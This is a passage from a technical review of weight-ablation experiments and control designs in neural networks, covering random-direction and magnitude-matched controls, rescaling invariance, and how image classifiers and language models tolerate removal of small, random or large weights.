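A second control keeps the selected weights and the size of the change but randomises its direction. Suppose the selected weights are 3 and 4. Zeroing them moves the pair by (−3, −4), a distance of 5. The control moves the same two weights by 5 in a random direction, which might turn them into (8, 4) or (0, 8). If both changes hurt equally, the network is sensitive to those weights, but there is nothing special about setting them to zero. (Adding one fixed amount to every selected weight, as Chen and colleagues did in image classifiers, equalises the change per weight instead.)

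For small changes, the curvature of the loss (the error that training reduces) gives a more exact account. Let w be the list of n selected weights, g the slope of the loss with respect to them and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

- zeroing changes the loss by about −g·w + ½ wᵀHw
- a random change of the same length changes it on average by about ½ ‖w‖² · tr(H)/n

where tr(H)/n is the average curvature over the selected weights. The slope drops out of the second expression because random directions are as likely to go up as down. The control therefore tests whether the loss rises faster on the way to zero than in a typical direction.

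In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) removed various fractions of the weights, smallest first, from a ResNet18 they had trained on CIFAR-100, without retraining it afterward. For each pruned network, they also shifted the same weights in a copy of the original by a random vector of the same length as the vector of removed weights.

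Pruning generally raised the training loss more than the random shifts did, but it sometimes lowered the test loss, which the random shifts never did. In a smaller convolutional network, pruning again raised the training loss more. It raised the test loss less than the random shifts did at moderate removal fractions and more at high ones, and it never lowered the test loss.

So the direction of the change matters, and the result depends on which data the experimenter uses to measure the loss. Part of the difference may come from scale. Zeroing the selected weights reduces their squared norm to zero, while a random shift of equal length doubles it on average. Zeroing therefore weakens the signals passing through the layer, while the random shift strengthens them, and a network with stored normalisation statistics can be sensitive to either change.

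Kuhn and colleagues ran the test to explain a larger result, a correlation between prunability and the generalisation gap across 324 convolutional networks. They defined a network's prunability as the smallest fraction of weights it can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. To find it, they removed 98% of the weights, then removed fewer in steps until the loss was within that limit. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rates on new data and on training data. Its rank correlation with prunability, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.65 when they removed the smallest weights and 0.58 when they removed random ones. Its correlation with tolerance to random noise, with more noise on larger weights, was 0.43. The standard error was 0.037, so the difference between the two removal rules is modest.

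Kuhn and colleagues conjecture that prunability predicts test loss better than noise tolerance does because pruning can improve the test loss and noise can't. Their further results fit this explanation only loosely. Among ResNet18s of different widths, where they had seen pruning improve the test loss, the two measures predicted it about equally well (0.48 and 0.45). Among the smaller convolutional networks, where pruning had never improved the test loss, prunability had a clear advantage (0.36 against 0.14).

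*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced removed weights with averages instead of random values. It used Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small language model, and removed either 75% or all of the weights from selected matrices. Replacing them with the matrix's overall mean gave almost the same result as zeroing, but this is a weak test because the mean was close to zero. Row and column means, which restore more of the original structure, preserved the ranking of damage, measured by how far the model's predictions moved. The generated text varied more, however, especially when every weight was replaced. In this model, the choice of zero seems to matter little for the ranking of damage and somewhat more for the exact symptoms.

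### Random sets matched by matrix and magnitude

The third control tests whether the targeted weights matter more than others of similar size in the same part of the network. It leaves the targeted weights intact and zeroes a matched random control, which is a random set with the same number of weights, the same distribution over layers and similar magnitudes.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used such a control in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* to study factual sycophancy, in which a language model gives up a correct answer because the user favours a wrong one or expresses doubt. They selected 1,000 weights, about one in ten million of those eligible, in each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

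For the selection they collected 512 examples per model in which the model had yielded to the user. Half the questions came from each of two multiple-choice datasets, with an equal balance of wrong suggestions and expressions of doubt. Each weight w received a pruning score, the average of

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic answer. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if w became zero, so a high score marks a weight whose removal should make that answer less likely. A second set of 512 examples, with neutral factual questions and ordinary instructions, gave each weight a preservation score, the average size of the same estimate regardless of its sign. Shapira and colleagues excluded the 0.005% of weights in each matrix with the highest preservation scores. They then ranked the rest by pruning score within each matrix, pooled the ranks across the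 model and zeroed the top 1,000 together.

Because the score multiplies the slope by the weight, it tends to favour large weights. An unrestricted random sample would probably contain smaller weights and make a weaker comparison. Shapira and colleagues therefore divided each matrix's weights into ten equal groups by magnitude, counted the targeted weights in each group, and drew the same number of other weights from that group. This gave one control set of 1,000 weights per model.

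Their main measure is the flip rate, the percentage of questions on which the model yields to the user. It resembles one minus conditional robust accuracy, with a misleading sentence in place of an attacked image, so here the experiment concerns input robustness. Some of the results are:

| Model and test | Original | Targeted weights zeroed | Matched random weights zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
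| Llama, new questions, same wording | 57.4% | 37.5% | 57.4% |
| Llama, user pushes back after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 84.7% |
| Llama, user gives an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 89.3% |
| Qwen, new questions, same wording | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.8% |
| Qwen, user wants a particular answer | 73.6% | 36.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen, user gives an argument | 72.1% | 45.5% | 72.6% |

Each model underwent twelve such tests, including some on a dataset not used in the selection. Zeroing the targeted weights lowered the flip rate by 17 to 38 points, while zeroing the control weights changed it by at most half a point. On twelve general tasks, from reading comprehension to writing code, the targeted ablation lowered scores by at most 3.7 points and the control by at most 2.4.

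The control rules out three simple explanations for the drop in sycophancy: that removing any 1,000 weights would cause it, that removing any 1,000 weights from those matrices would, and that removing 1,000 weights of roughly that size would. It doesn't by itself show that the weights are specific to sycophancy. When a source that the prompt described as reliable offered the correct answer to a question Llama had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.14 in the original model but by only 2.86 after the targeted ablation. (The log-odds of an answer with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)).) In Qwen the rise shrank from 24.86 to 18.72. The models therefore gained input robustness but lost some useful responsiveness to evidence. The log-odds results cover only the original and targeted models, so they don't show how the matched control would have behaved on this test.

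Shapira and colleagues repeated the weight selection with examples in which a reliable source, instead of the user, made the claim. The new set shared 30% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Qwen and 39% in Llama. By comparison, repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of about 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, while selecting on plain factual recall gave about 1% in both. The sycophancy weights seem to have more to do with accepting claims from the prompt than with flattering the user or knowing facts.

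### How close the match has to be

With ten magnitude groups, the top group covers a wide range. In a matrix of 16 million normally distributed weights, it starts at 1.6 standard deviations, and its largest member should lie near 5.4. Two weights in that group can differ by a factor of more than three in magnitude and more than ten in squared norm. If the targeted weights were mostly among the largest in the group, the control would still be the weaker intervention. Reporting the total squared norm of both sets would show whether this happened, and using narrower groups at the top would reduce the problem.

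The control also doesn't account for the inputs that weights multiply. Removing targeted weights that multiply the few very large features inside a language model would change a layer's output more than removing control weights of the same magnitude. Grouping weights by a score that includes the input, such as Wanda's, would correct for this. In the sycophancy experiment, performance on general tasks fell only slightly, which is evidence against the idea that removing the targeted weights simply disrupted the whole model more.

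A single control set can't show how much the result depends on which weights were drawn. The twelve tests per model don't help, because they all reuse the same 1,000 random weights. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) examined this problem for attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between words, by repeating a matched random ablation with eight more draws. The draw made little difference in OLMo 1B, where the standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points, but in Pythia 1B an apparent effect of the control mostly reflected differences between draws. The paper recommends using one draw only when the control has a small effect in one direction. Random removal changed the flip rates in the sycophancy experiment very little, but that experiment removed weights instead of heads, so the recommendation may not apply. A few more draws would take little compute.

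A more basic limit is that matching by magnitude cannot test whether large weights matter more than small ones. If an experiment removes the entire largest tenth of a matrix, no weights of similar size remain to serve as a control. The method can test whether some large weights matter more than others, but to compare large weights with small ones, the experimenter has to go back to matching the amount removed.

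### Why magnitude is not a property of the function

All of these controls treat a weight's magnitude as a fact about the network. In many networks it is partly a choice of units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Take a network with two such units, which for positive x computes

f(x) = 1·1·x + 2·2·x = 5x

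The first unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of 2. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the unit still contributes x, because 10 × 0.1 = 1, and f is the same for every input.

| | Original | First unit rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First unit's weights | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Second unit's weights | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
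| Output after removing a largest weight | x | 4x |
| Output after removing a smallest weight | 4x | 4x |
| Share of squared norm in one largest weight | 40% | 93% |

Originally, removing one of the largest weights cuts the output by four fifths. After the rescaling, removing the largest weight cuts it by one fifth, the same as removing the smallest. Matching the squared norm doesn't help, because the rescaling also changes the norms. The random-shift control also depends on how the weights are scaled. After the rescaling, the first unit's pair of weights has a length of about 10, and a shift of that length could change the outgoing weight from 0.1 to 7.

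Rescaling does not change the effect of deleting a particular weight, though. Zeroing the first unit's incoming weight leaves 4x whether that weight was 1 or 10. Rescaling changes only the order in which the magnitude rules remove weights. Random removal does not depend on magnitude, so its results stay the same.

People don't normally multiply a network's weights by arbitrary factors after training. Training also often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which favours balanced pairs among those with the same product. For example, the sum is 2 for weights of 1 and 1, but about 100 for 10 and 0.1. Magnitudes may therefore be meaningful in networks trained in the usual way, even if the function a network computes doesn't determine them.

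In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on the ImageNet photographs and chose which weights to remove by magnitude, either directly or after multiplying random channels by 1, 128 or 4,096 and dividing the next layer's weights to compensate. They also chose weights using their own score, which rescaling can't affect. In every case they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained them, so only the choice of weights differed. The unpruned network reached 67.7% accuracy.

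| Share removed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude, original scaling | 69.0% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Magnitude, after random rescaling | 68.8% | 68.7% | 63.1% | 57.5% | 15.8% |
| Rescaling-invariant score | 68.6% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 67.9% | 66.0% |

Rescaling did not change the original network's behaviour, but it made magnitude a poor guide to which weights to remove. With the scaling that training had produced, magnitude worked as well as the invariant score. Because the networks were retrained after removal, these are pruning results and give little evidence of how removing weights by either score would affect a network without retraining.

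### Scores that rescaling does not change

Gonon and colleagues propose scoring each weight by the paths that pass through it from the network's input to its output. Each path contributes the product of the magnitudes of all its weights, and the score is the sum of these products. In the small example, each weight of the first unit scores 1 and each weight of the second scores 4. After the rescaling, the first unit's path still gives 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the order of the scores doesn't change. A single automatic-differentiation pass computes all the scores without listing every path, which would take far too long in a large network. For ResNet-18, the pass takes about 32 milliseconds.

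Removing a set of weights changes any single output by at most the sum of their scores multiplied by the largest input value or 1, whichever is larger. For x = 1, removing one of the second unit's weights changes the output by 4, which equals this limit.

But the guarantee can be very loose, because the score adds magnitudes and ignores signs. If two units contribute 4x and −4x, removing both changes nothing, yet the limit allows a change of 8x when x is above 1. The score also doesn't depend on data, so it counts paths that never become active and inputs that are always zero. Gonon and colleagues point out that each removal changes the scores of the remaining weights, which their method doesn't recompute. Their theory doesn't cover attention, which is central to most language models, and they tested the score only by removing the lowest-scoring weights and retraining. A natural further test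 would be to remove the highest-scoring weights first, without retraining.

Several scores designed for other purposes have the same invariance. The sycophancy study's −w · ∂ℓ/∂w has it because multiplying a weight by 10 divides the slope by 10, although the magnitude groups in the study's control are not invariant. Le Cun and colleagues' saliency has it because the curvature falls by a factor of 100, but Gonon and colleagues note that this invariance holds in theory and fails in practice. Rescaling doesn't change Wanda's ranking as long as the ranking compares only weights that feed the same output. Rescaling a unit multiplies the scores of all its incoming weights by the same factor, and in the next layer the larger activation cancels the smaller weight.

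To rank whole units for removal, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) multiplies the variance of each unit's activation by the squared norm of its outgoing weights. Rescaling a unit's activation and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves this product unchanged, but doing so across units can put a ranking by variance alone in any order.

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how attention weights can also be rescaled: multiplying the query matrix by a number and dividing the key matrix by the same number leaves their combined effect unchanged. The same holds for the value and output matrices. Ranking weights within each matrix removes the effect of this scaling, but a global ranking would favour whichever matrix happened to have the larger scale.

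Another remedy is to put the network into a standard form before ranking by magnitude. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) uses the version in which the two matrices of such a pair have equal norms, to study training. However, more than one standard form is reasonable, and the choice can change which weights rank smallest. Balancing each unit in the small example gives weights of 1 and 1 for the first and 2 and 2 for the second, so smallest-first removal cuts the first unit and leaves 4x. Gonon and colleagues use a form in which each unit's incoming weights have norm 1, which gives 1 and 1 for the first unit and 1 and 4 for the second. Three weights now tie for smallest, and one of them belongs to the second unit. Removing that unit leaves only x.

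## Removing random weights and the smallest weights: measuring redundancy

A network is redundant if it can lose weights and still do its task. Removing weights at random measures how much the network depends on its weights on average, while removing the smallest first measures how many it can lose when each removal changes the weights only slightly. Both methods use ordinary inputs, so robustness here means tolerance of weight removal.

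### What a flat or steep curve means

Suppose a network has N eligible weights and each one disappears independently with probability p. Write A(p) for the accuracy averaged over all possible draws, and a_i for the accuracy after deleting weight i alone. The slope of the curve at its start is

A′(0) = Σ_i (a_i − A(0))

because when p is tiny, almost every draw removes either nothing or a single weight. The sum equals N times the average effect of deleting one weight. A flat start therefore means that the typical weight makes little difference on its own, which still leaves room for a few that make a great difference.

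At larger removal fractions, the curve also depends on whether weights can stand in for each other. The table gives the share of random draws in which three imaginary networks would still work:

| What the network needs | 10% removed | 50% removed | 80% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One particular weight | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| All of ten particular weights | 35% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| Any one of ten particular weights | almost 100% | 99.9% | 89% |

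The average in the top row falls in a straight line, even though each copy of that network either works or fails. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) reports a roughly similar curve. Under random removal without retraining, accuracy fell at a nearly constant rate, then a little more slowly, and reached its minimum at about 80% removal. That curve could also come from averaging runs, with a growing share failing outright as more weights are removed.

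Small random removals can also miss a critical weight. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), zeroing a small random set of weights, matched in magnitude to a targeted set, had almost no effect over three draws. This is consistent with most weights in a large model being individually unimportant. But if a model had one indispensable weight, randomly removing 1% of the weights would include it in only one draw in a hundred on average.

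Removing the smallest weights first barely changes the network initially, because those weights hold so little of the squared norm. A long stretch of flat performance is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence of how the network would perform without larger weights. An early decline is more informative, because it means the network relies on the combined effect of many small weights.

In 2020, Van Gelder and colleagues tested sparse digit classifiers and found that how well the networks held up depended on the removal rule. Those built with RigL held up well mainly when the smallest weights were removed first. The researchers partly expected this, because RigL keeps removing the smallest weights during training, so the network has little chance to depend on them. Two other methods produced networks that did slightly better under random removal. Discovering Neural Wirings keeps only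 the largest weights in each layer active during training, and iterative magnitude pruning repeatedly trains a network, removes its smallest weights and resets the rest. Van Gelder and colleagues suggest that these networks are more redundant, but they had only three training runs per method and the difference was small.

### Easy and hard digit pairs

Jankowski and colleagues removed the smallest weights first to test whether redundancy depends on the task. They measured the visual similarity of every pair of digits in MNIST, then used the least similar pair, 0 and 7, as the easy task and the most similar pair, 7 and 9, as the hard one. They chose an easy and a hard pair of clothing types from Fashion-MNIST in the same way.

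Jankowski and colleagues trained 100 networks per task, each with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, for at most ten passes through the data. They did not retrain the networks after removing weights.

The intact networks were highly accurate on both tasks. As the smallest weights were removed, the hard-task networks failed sooner on both datasets. The spread of the weights doesn't explain this, because the easy-task networks had the narrower spread on the digit dataset but the wider spread on the clothing dataset. Networks with 32 or 128 hidden units showed similar trends.

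The results are stranger when each surviving weight is replaced by its sign, +1 or −1. With no weights removed, the sign-only hard-task networks perform near chance. As smallest-first removal proceeds, their accuracy jumps, and at some removal fractions it exceeds that of the same networks with full-precision weights. The sign-only easy-task networks also improve. Neither random nor largest-first removal has this effect.

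To see why, suppose a neuron has weights 0.9, 0.8, −0.02, −0.01 and −0.03, and every input is 1. Its output is 1.64. Replacing each weight with its sign changes the output to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the three tiny weights now count as much as the two large ones. Removing the three smallest weights then gives 2, which has the right sign. Removing three at random instead gives −0.4 on average, and removing the two largest gives −3. Removing the smallest weights first helps because it takes out the weights that the conversion to signs had inflated, so the improvement is not evidence that small weights harm the original network.

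Jankowski and colleagues then reversed the signs of the smallest weights instead of deleting them. Reversing a weight of 0.01 changes it by only 0.02 in the original network, but every reversal in the sign-only version is a change of 2. Reversing some of the smallest weights raised the accuracy of the sign-only networks on both tasks, up to a peak. Adding moderate random noise before taking the signs also helped, probably because it can reverse small weights but not large ones. When the noise was much larger than the typical weight, accuracy fell to near chance.

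In the single-neuron example, reversing one of the three small weights changes the output from −1 to 1. Jankowski and colleagues warn against concluding from such gains that the smallest weights are the most critical. They think disturbing these weights suppresses noisy signs.

Shuffling tests separate the effect of the weights' signs from the effect of their sizes. The simplest version randomly shuffles the positive weights in a layer among the positive connections, and the negative weights among the negative connections. This hardly affected the easy-task networks but made the hard-task networks much less accurate. Another version keeps the number of positive and negative connections each neuron has but changes which connections they are, and this reduced accuracy to chance. Of seven kinds of shuffling, only the three that left every sign in place preserved high accuracy.

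For an easy task, then, a connection's sign matters much more than its size. If the sizes can be shuffled among connections with little loss in performance, a connection that survives smallest-first removal does not necessarily have a special role.

Jankowski and colleagues compared, for all pairs of digits, the accuracy lost by keeping only the weights' signs with the accuracy lost by shuffling their sizes. The two losses had a rank correlation of 0.96. Accuracy on 0 and 3 barely changed, while accuracy on 1 and 7 fell to about 50% with signs alone. They propose using such losses to measure how hard a task is for a network, which would also work for data other than images.

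They also ran the tests on DistilBERT, a language model with about 65 million parameters, using it to find names in text. Removing the smallest weights from one layer at a time did more damage in early layers than in late ones. They suggest that later layers are more resilient partly because residual connections carry signals past a damaged layer. Because the tests damaged only one layer at a time, they don't show how many weights the whole model could lose at once.

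### Extreme removal in very small networks

A related experiment found far more redundancy. In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) trained networks with 2 to 64 hidden neurons on five pairs of digits, from 0 and 1 (easy) to 4 and 9 (hard), using three random seeds, and then removed the smallest weights without retraining.

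On the digits 0 and 1, removing 99% of the weights changed most networks' F1 scores by about 10⁻⁵. In a network with 24 hidden neurons, that leaves about 188 of 18,840 weights. On 4 and 9, the drop was around 10⁻², and some networks on the harder tasks improved slightly. Kumar suggests that removal deleted small weights that had fitted quirks of the training data. Larger losses were rare and occurred mostly above 95% removal, in networks that had barely enough neurons for their task.

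In both experiments, networks trained on the hard pair of digits were more fragile, but those of Jankowski and colleagues lost accuracy quickly, while Kumar's lost very little. The two experiments used different digit pairs and different training. Kumar used plain gradient descent for 100 passes through the training data, while Jankowski and colleagues used the Adam optimiser for at most ten. The fraction of weights a network can lose therefore depends on more than the task.

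The images may also account for part of the 99%. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in nearly every picture, so the weights attached to them are almost always multiplied by zero. Those weights also get almost no gradient from the data during training, so they may stay near their small starting values. Removing the smallest weights first can delete them without lowering accuracy. Kumar didn't test random removal, which would have shown whether the remaining weights could also substitute for each other.

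Kumar also looked for "dead" neurons, which output zero for every image, and found none in three networks after removing 95% of their weights. He concluded that the essential connections are spread across the whole hidden layer. The lack of dead neurons is weak evidence for this, because the 24-neuron network still has about 39 weights per neuron. A neuron also counts as alive if it responds to a single image, even if the response isn't useful.

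### Language models and the features that survive

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, removed weights from three small language models without retraining. They compared smallest-first removal ("magnitude" in the table) with Wanda, the score that also takes a weight's inputs into account. The table shows the perplexity on WikiText-2, where lower is better and a dash marks a combination without a result:

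| Weights removed | Gemma 3 1B, magnitude | Gemma 3 1B, Wanda | Gemma 2 2B, magnitude | Gemma 2 2B, Wanda | Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude | Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.2 | 64.2 | 410 | 410 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 20% | 93.8 | 286 | – | – | – | – |
| 30% | 333 | 822 | 2,359 | 489 | – | 20.9 |
| 40% | 4,472 | 9,315 | – | – | – | – |
| 50% | over 10⁶ | 34,020 | 303,290 | 904 | 2,583 | 53.1 |
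| 60% | over 10⁶ | 110,751 | – | – | – | – |

These models are much less redundant than the digit networks. Removing the smallest fifth of Gemma 3's weights raised its perplexity by nearly half. Magnitude pruning outperformed Wanda on Gemma 3 when 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights were removed, although Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently outperforms magnitude. The two methods also differed in more than how they scored weights, because the researchers ranked magnitudes across the whole model but ranked Wanda scores within each row of a matrix. The intact Gemma 2 had an abnormally high perplexity of 410, which they think may come from testing with short passages of 256 tokens.

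They then used sparse autoencoders to compare the models' internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activations from a few "features" chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature is a direction in activation space. They trained one autoencoder on the intact model and another on the pruned model. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

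By this measure, 71% of Llama's features survived the removal of half its weights with Wanda, compared with 51% with magnitude pruning. Features that rarely fire survived best. In Gemma 3 with the smallest 30% of weights removed, 76% of the features in the rarest fifth survived, but only 15% of those in the most frequent fifth.

The survival figures are hard to interpret, however. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random seeds, under 4% of the features matched. Survival rates between different models apparently reached 50% to 80% because those autoencoders started from the same seed. Features that rarely fire also receive few updates in training, so they may stay close to that shared starting point. This, rather than anything in the language model, could explain some of the advantage of rare features.

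If pruning keeps what a model needs, the features that survive should affect its output more than those that don't. To test this, Borobia and colleagues zeroed each of the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features in turn, fed the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model, and measured how far the next-token predictions moved from the original ones. In the intact Gemma 3, the average movement was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst. Across three models, each tested both intact and pruned, the two groups never differed by more than 1.2%.

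They conclude that survival does not predict causal importance, but the test may not have been sensitive enough to find a difference. The reconstruction misses 36% to 41% of the variance in the intact models' activations, so feeding it back disturbs the model even before any feature is removed. As they describe it, the protocol doesn't subtract that disturbance, which would be the same for both groups. Their numbers fit this explanation, since after Wanda removed 30% of the weights, the reconstruction error and the average movement both fell in the two Gemma models and both rose in Llama. The result is a good reason not to treat survival as a sign of importance, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

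Perplexity can also miss specific failures, because it averages over every word in a text. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude gave a perplexity of 74.6, better than the 140.1 from removing random attention heads, but the model with neurons removed picked the right name only 17.7% of the time, far worse than guessing between the two. Faumi removed whole neurons and heads, so the numbers don't apply to removing single weights, but a reasonable perplexity could hide the same kind of failure there.

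### Are small weights dispensable?

Small weights can matter together even if none matters alone. Suppose 10,000 weights of size 0.01 feed one neuron and every input is 1. If their signs are random, their contributions mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. The sizes and norm of the weights are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine whether the network needs these weights. Average accuracy may not reveal this either, if removing the weights harms only a minority of inputs.

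Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such damage in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each removal fraction, removing the smallest weights gradually during training so the remaining weights could adapt. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But in 637 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. For 5,136 of the test images, about a tenth, the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the 30 unpruned ones.

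Hooker and colleagues call these images "pruning identified exemplars". The intact networks already found them hard, with an accuracy of about 40%. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of the images:

| Property | Exemplars | Other images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several objects in the picture | 59% | 40% |
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 44% | 9% |
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20% | 9% |

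Some of the disagreement would occur without any pruning. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes should pass by chance. Storing the weights at lower precision (16 bits) left accuracy at 76.65% but produced 58 significant classes and 2,019 exemplars. Much of that is probably ordinary variation between separately trained groups of networks. Removing 90% of the weights has effects well above this level.

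It is less clear whether the damage comes from losing small weights in particular. Hooker and colleagues conclude that heavy pruning affects classes more unevenly than reduced precision does. But networks with 30% of their weights removed had the same average accuracy as networks that used 8-bit numbers throughout, 76.46%, and fewer significantly affected classes, 68 against 119, so pruning was no more uneven at equal accuracy. A network may change its label for an image on the borderline between two classes under almost any disturbance.

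Work on text also suggests that disagreement is not peculiar to small weights. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, compared intact and pruned versions of two text classifiers, BERT and an older recurrent design, with 30 initialisations for each setting. One dataset asks whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On that task, BERT's pruned and intact versions disagreed on these shares of the examples, after fine-tuning to repair the damage:

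| Rule | 20% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest-first | 3% | 6% | 12% | 16% |
| Random | 4% | 11% | 17% | 66% |

Random removal caused more disagreement at every fraction. (We'd expect about 66% disagreement from a model that gives every example the same one of three answers.) As with images, the pruned models did worst on examples that the intact models already found hard. Tropeano and colleagues also report that these texts are longer and more complex, but the differences are small. For BERT on this dataset, averaged over the pruning methods, they were at most 2% longer and 3% harder to read.

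In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) propose the stronger hypothesis that a pretrained language model's small weights encode knowledge it needs for difficult tasks. The name refers to DNA that doesn't code for proteins, some of which biologists once dismissed as useless and later found to have functions. In most of their tests, they remove the smallest weights from Vicuna, a chat model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and don't retrain it.

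The experiments varied task difficulty in several ways, such as giving a multiple-choice question more options, withholding worked examples, or making the model answer from memory instead of from a passage. On easier versions, removing about 10% to 15% of the weights did little harm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering over 50 subjects, removing 14% of the weights did not lower accuracy when the model was given five worked examples, but it did when the model was given none. In general, removing the same share of weights hurt performance more on harder versions.

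Part of this pattern may arise because Yin and colleagues divide the change in accuracy by the original accuracy without correcting for guessing. Suppose a model scores 70% on questions with two options and 50% on questions with four, and an ablation halves its advantage over chance on both. The scores fall to 60% and 37.5%, relative drops of 14% and 25%. The four-option task appears more fragile even though the model has lost the same share of its ability on each. This wouldn't affect the comparison between different numbers of worked examples, because chance accuracy stays the same.

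Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern with Wanda and SparseGPT, which don't choose weights by magnitude alone. They count this as support for the hypothesis, but it also suggests that hard tasks may be sensitive to losing weights in general. Removing random weights with the same total squared norm would help to distinguish these two explanations. If performance on the hard tasks fell just as much, the small weights would have no special connection to difficulty.

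In their comparison of pruning with reduced precision, the rank correlation between the amount of compression and the loss was at least 0.975 for pruning and between 0.32 and 0.87 for reduced precision. But reduced precision sometimes improved performance, so its correlation may be weaker partly because it did too little damage to show a clear trend.

Yin and colleagues' best evidence comes from fine-tuning RoBERTa, another language model. They compared networks that kept their small weights with networks that had them removed, including some that could regrow the missing weights from zero during fine-tuning. The networks that kept the original values did better, even when those values stayed frozen. On easier tasks, freezing the smallest 90% of weights did not hurt performance. So the original values of the small weights were useful, and fine-tuning did not fully replace them. Yin and colleagues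 call the loss irreversible, but they tested recovery only by fine-tuning on the task, which uses far less data than the original training.

The effect of removing weights also depends on what makes a task difficult. According to *The Cost of Scaling Down Large Language Models*, removing more than 30% of a model's weights significantly hurts its recall of facts from training, but the model largely keeps its ability to use information in the prompt even when 60% to 70% are removed. Yin and colleagues likewise found that answering from memory is more fragile than answering from a passage. A model that still does well on reading comprehension after weights are removed may therefore have lost many of its facts.

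## Removing the largest weights: when a few parameters carry the network

A network that still works without most of its small weights may fail after losing very few of its large ones. Large weights hold most of the squared norm, so some of that damage is unsurprising. It is harder to explain which of the large weights matter and why. Robustness here means tolerance of weight loss, tested on ordinary inputs.

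### All three removal orders in the same networks

In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok and colleagues applied all three removal rules to networks that classify small images, such as handwritten digits and letters. Each network had three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, with 1% of the possible connections into those layers, or about 28,000 weights. After every pass through the data, the training procedure deleted the smallest weights and added the same number of new connections. The researchers did not retrain the networks after removing weights, and they averaged the results over 32 networks.

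The names of the rules are easy to misread, because "reverse" order is the usual order in pruning:

| Rule | Name in the paper | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest-first | Weight Order Pruning | Reaches its minimum with 1% to 5% of weights removed |
| Random | Random Pruning | Falls steadily, reaching its minimum at about 80% |
| Smallest-first | Reverse Weight Order Pruning | Can fall only slightly up to 80%, then drops steeply |

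The paper's discussion gives the first minimum as 3% to 10% instead. In either case, removing a few hundred to a few thousand weights was enough to ruin the networks. The abstract mentions an "adversarial attack", but the experiments alter the weights, not the inputs.

We can check roughly whether the size of the change explains this. Above a peak near zero, the number of weights falls off almost exponentially with magnitude. If the fall were exactly exponential, the largest fraction p of the weights would hold this share of the squared norm:

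p(t² + 2t + 2)/2, where t = −ln p

That gives the largest 1% of weights 16% of the squared norm, the largest 5% of weights 42%, and the smallest 80% of weights 22%. Randomly removing 16% to 42% of the weights removes as much squared norm on average as removing the largest 1% to 5%, but leaves accuracy well above its minimum. So the amount of squared norm removed probably doesn't fully explain the collapse. It could still depend on which layers lost the most, especially as each hidden neuron has only eight to ten incoming weights on average.

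The tolerance of smallest-first removal is less surprising, because training kept deleting the smallest weights, as it does with RigL.

Sulyok and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the new connections during training. Networks with randomly placed new connections ended up with more medium-to-large weights, and they tolerated smallest-first removal better on all four datasets. The two kinds of network differed only slightly under largest-first removal, and which one did better depended on the dataset. The researchers explain the first result by assuming that large weights contribute more to accuracy, which is plausible but is also what the ablation was supposed to test.

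### Which large weights matter in image classifiers

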